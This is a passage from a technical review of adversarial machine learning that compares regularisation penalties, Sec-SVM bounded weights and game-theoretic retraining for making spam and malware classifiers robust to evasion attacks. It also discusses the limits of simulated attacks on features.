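where d is the number of features, ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm and ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. E is 0.2 for the filter that uses two of the ten words and 1 for the filter that uses all ten. They considered the earlier proposals heuristic, because nobody had established when even weights were the best defence. The equivalence theorem of Xu and colleagues supplied a condition. If the adversary has a budget for the sum of the absolute changes, the matching penalty is the l-infinity norm, which tends to produce weights of equal size.

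### Five penalties under attack

Demontis and colleagues then trained SVMs with five penalties: the usual squared l2 norm, the l1 norm, the l-infinity norm, and two mixtures. The elastic net combines the l1 norm with the squared l2 norm. The octagonal penalty, which they introduced, is

(1 - ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞,

with ρ between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ gives more zero weights, which saves memory and computing time on a phone or other small device.

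Each of the two tests used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, half for training and half for testing, and was repeated five times. The adversary knew the classifier exactly.

- **Spam.** The data came from TREC 2007, with 200 features recording whether a word was present. The adversary could add or remove a limited number of words.
- **Malicious PDF files.** The 114 features counted keywords that correspond to actions in the file. The adversary could only add keywords, up to the highest count seen in training.

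As the number of changes grew, detection at false-alarm rates of up to 10% fell most slowly for the SVM with the l-infinity penalty. The octagonal SVM also resisted attack reasonably well and had far fewer nonzero weights. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the l-infinity penalty can "drastically outperform" the usual one when the adversary changes few features.

On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the ordinary SVM although its weights were less even. An adversary who can only add keywords can exploit only negative weights, since a keyword with a positive weight makes the file look more suspicious. Adding one keyword lowers the score by at most 0.1 if the weights are 0.9 and -0.1, but by as much as 0.5 if they are a perfectly even 0.5 and -0.5. Evenness is therefore a poor measure of security when the adversary can change features in only one direction.

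The tuning of the classifiers also affects the comparison. Each SVM's settings were chosen to maximise a sum of ordinary accuracy, evenness and sparsity, with evenness weighted twice as heavily as sparsity for the spam data. Using this criterion assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. A stricter comparison would have tuned every penalty for detection under a simulated attack.

An experiment on handwritten digits compared a few large changes with many small ones. The adversary altered a 9 so that the classifier would label it an 8. In one attack, the changes in brightness could total at most 2,000, enough to switch about eight pixels fully on or off. In the other, the changes could have a Euclidean length of at most 250, or about 9 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly. The l-infinity and octagonal SVMs resisted the first attack better, and the ordinary and elastic-net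 SVMs resisted the second better. The experiment was an illustration with a single image, and it did not include an attack limited in the l-infinity norm, the case where theory recommends an l1 penalty.

### How many words can the adversary change?

The l-infinity norm only approximates the effect of attacks on word features, because an adversary can remove each word only once. If the adversary changes K words, the score falls by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. For example, with one weight of 0.5 and five of 0.1, three changes can lower the score by at most 0.7, but three times the l-infinity norm is 1.5.

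This sum is a norm of w, equal to the l-infinity norm when K = 1 and the l1 norm when K is the total number of features. The matching penalty therefore moves from l-infinity towards l1 as the adversary can change more words. A mixture of the two, such as the octagonal penalty, roughly approximates it for values of K in between. The feature-deletion SVM uses the same idea but counts only the words that each message contains.

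### Unequal costs and nonlinear filters

Penalties apply equally to both classes, although spammers alter only spam. In *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) therefore weights errors on malicious and legitimate examples differently. The thesis cites a result by Katsumata and Takeda that changing this weighting has the same effect as assuming larger disturbances for some examples than for others. In a linear filter, this can move the boundary away from the malicious examples, so the adversary must make larger changes. Russu warns that the filter may then block more legitimate mail, and tests detection at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%.

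In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu reports that a suitable penalty and unequal costs can greatly improve a linear filter's security. Tests on spam and PDF malware support this. For nonlinear SVMs, the paper puts more emphasis on the kernel. It recommends a Laplacian kernel, which uses l1 distances, against a few large changes, and a Gaussian kernel, which uses squared Euclidean distances, against many small ones.

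Russu's mathematical argument for the choice of kernel has two flaws. It applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not always satisfy it. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. The argument also replaces the kernel value in every term with a lower bound, which reverses the inequality for legitimate training examples because their coefficients are negative. The recommendation may still be sound, but its support has to come from experiments.

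### Bounded weights for Android malware

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tried to protect Drebin, an Android malware detector that can run on a phone. Drebin records whether an app contains certain features, such as a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a sensitive system function or a network address. A linear SVM uses these features to classify the app.

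Sec-SVM minimises the usual SVM objective but keeps each weight between a lower and an upper limit. If no weight can exceed 0.1 in size, an app with a score of 2 needs at least 20 feature changes to reach the boundary. The limits have an effect because the hinge loss fixes the scale of the scores.

Separate limits also let the data miner account for what the adversary can do to each feature, whereas the l-infinity penalty treats all weights alike. If an app needs a permission to function, removing the request would break the app, so a large positive weight on that permission is fairly safe. A large negative weight is dangerous because any app can request permissions it does not use.

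The researchers chose the limits by adding accuracy without an attack to average accuracy under simulated attacks with an increasing number of changes. They considered adversaries whose knowledge ranged from nothing to the exact weights. Some could only add features, while others could also remove them from the app's code. Sec-SVM outperformed existing classifiers, including some designed for security, and detected only slightly less malware when nobody attacked. It also gave some protection against a commercial tool that disguises code without targeting Drebin.

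### When choosing few features helps the adversary

Designers often reduce the number of features before training to save computation and avoid overfitting. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik tested whether this makes evasion easier. They ranked words by how much their frequencies differed between spam and legitimate mail, then trained classifiers on the highest-ranked ones. For Enron email, they used 3,172 training messages and 2,000 test messages, with between 5 and 1,000 words as features. They also used the Ling-Spam collection and a set of internet advertisements.

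The number of features that gave the lowest error without an attack was usually too small once the adversary could respond. This happened with naive Bayes, a neural network, and linear and nonlinear SVMs. The problem was worse when the adversary could substitute one word for another. If a filter uses "money" but not "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and remove a word the filter relies on without changing what the message means. Methods that count every changed word in full, even when the replacement means the same, therefore underestimate how easily a spammer can evade the filter.

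One attempted remedy combined interchangeable words into a single feature that records whether any of them appears. This often worked well on the Enron messages but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

Their second remedy was a Stackelberg game in which the data miner leads, using hinge loss with an l1 penalty. Each adversary looks for the lowest-cost change that gets its message through, and leaves the message alone if that change costs too much. The tests limited the total cost to 5 or 20 and the number of trial messages to 5 or 10. On all three data sets, the game's classifier made fewer errors under attack than both an ordinary SVM and the 2011 Stackelberg models of Brückner and Scheffer. As the adversary was allowed more trials, the solution used more features, despite the l1 penalty. Under attack, relying on few words can increase the loss by more than it reduces the penalty.

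*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) also compares the game's classifier with an SVM that uses an l-infinity penalty, the one that theory matches to this adversary. The game's classifier again did significantly better. This is compatible with the results of Demontis and colleagues, who compared penalties with one another and not with training on simulated attacks. The l-infinity penalty protects against an adversary who can also alter legitimate mail and make fractional changes, but the adversary in the test could do neither. The game's classifier had a further advantage because it was tested against the kind of adversary it was designed for.

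The game can handle only dozens of features, far fewer than most spam filters use. Li and Vorobeychik therefore also propose a simpler method that works with any classifier:

1. Train on the original data.
2. Find a successful evasion for each malicious example, if the adversary has one.
3. Add the new evasions to the training data and retrain.
4. Stop when no new ones appear.

This took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments, worked with thousands of features and performed nearly as well as the game. Because the data miner keeps all earlier attacks in the training set, the process cannot cycle for ever, as it can in the game of Balcan and colleagues, and it must stop if the number of possible messages is finite. If the simulated adversary always finds its best attack, the final training loss is an upper bound on the classifier's loss under attack. The method also remained fairly robust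 when the test adversary behaved differently from the one assumed in training.

### What the simulated attacks leave out

A simulation that edits a list of features can produce an app that nobody could build. According to the Android study, removing a permission may disable part of an app, and a mistake in removing a system call can make Android close it. Hiding one suspicious item may also introduce others. An adversary who has to change many features therefore faces more difficulty than the number of changes suggests, which strengthens the case for even weights. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, also stress that malware must keep its malicious function while it evades detection. They treat attacks on the actual files, called "problem space" attacks, as a separate line of research from attacks on features.

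Other omissions make the simulated adversaries too weak. The Android study excludes apps that hide nearly all their code until they run, because no choice of weights helps when the detector never receives the relevant features. Catching these apps requires a detector that monitors what an app does. The five-penalty comparison also drew its training and test examples at random from the same collections, so it did not measure how well each penalty works as spam and malware change over time.
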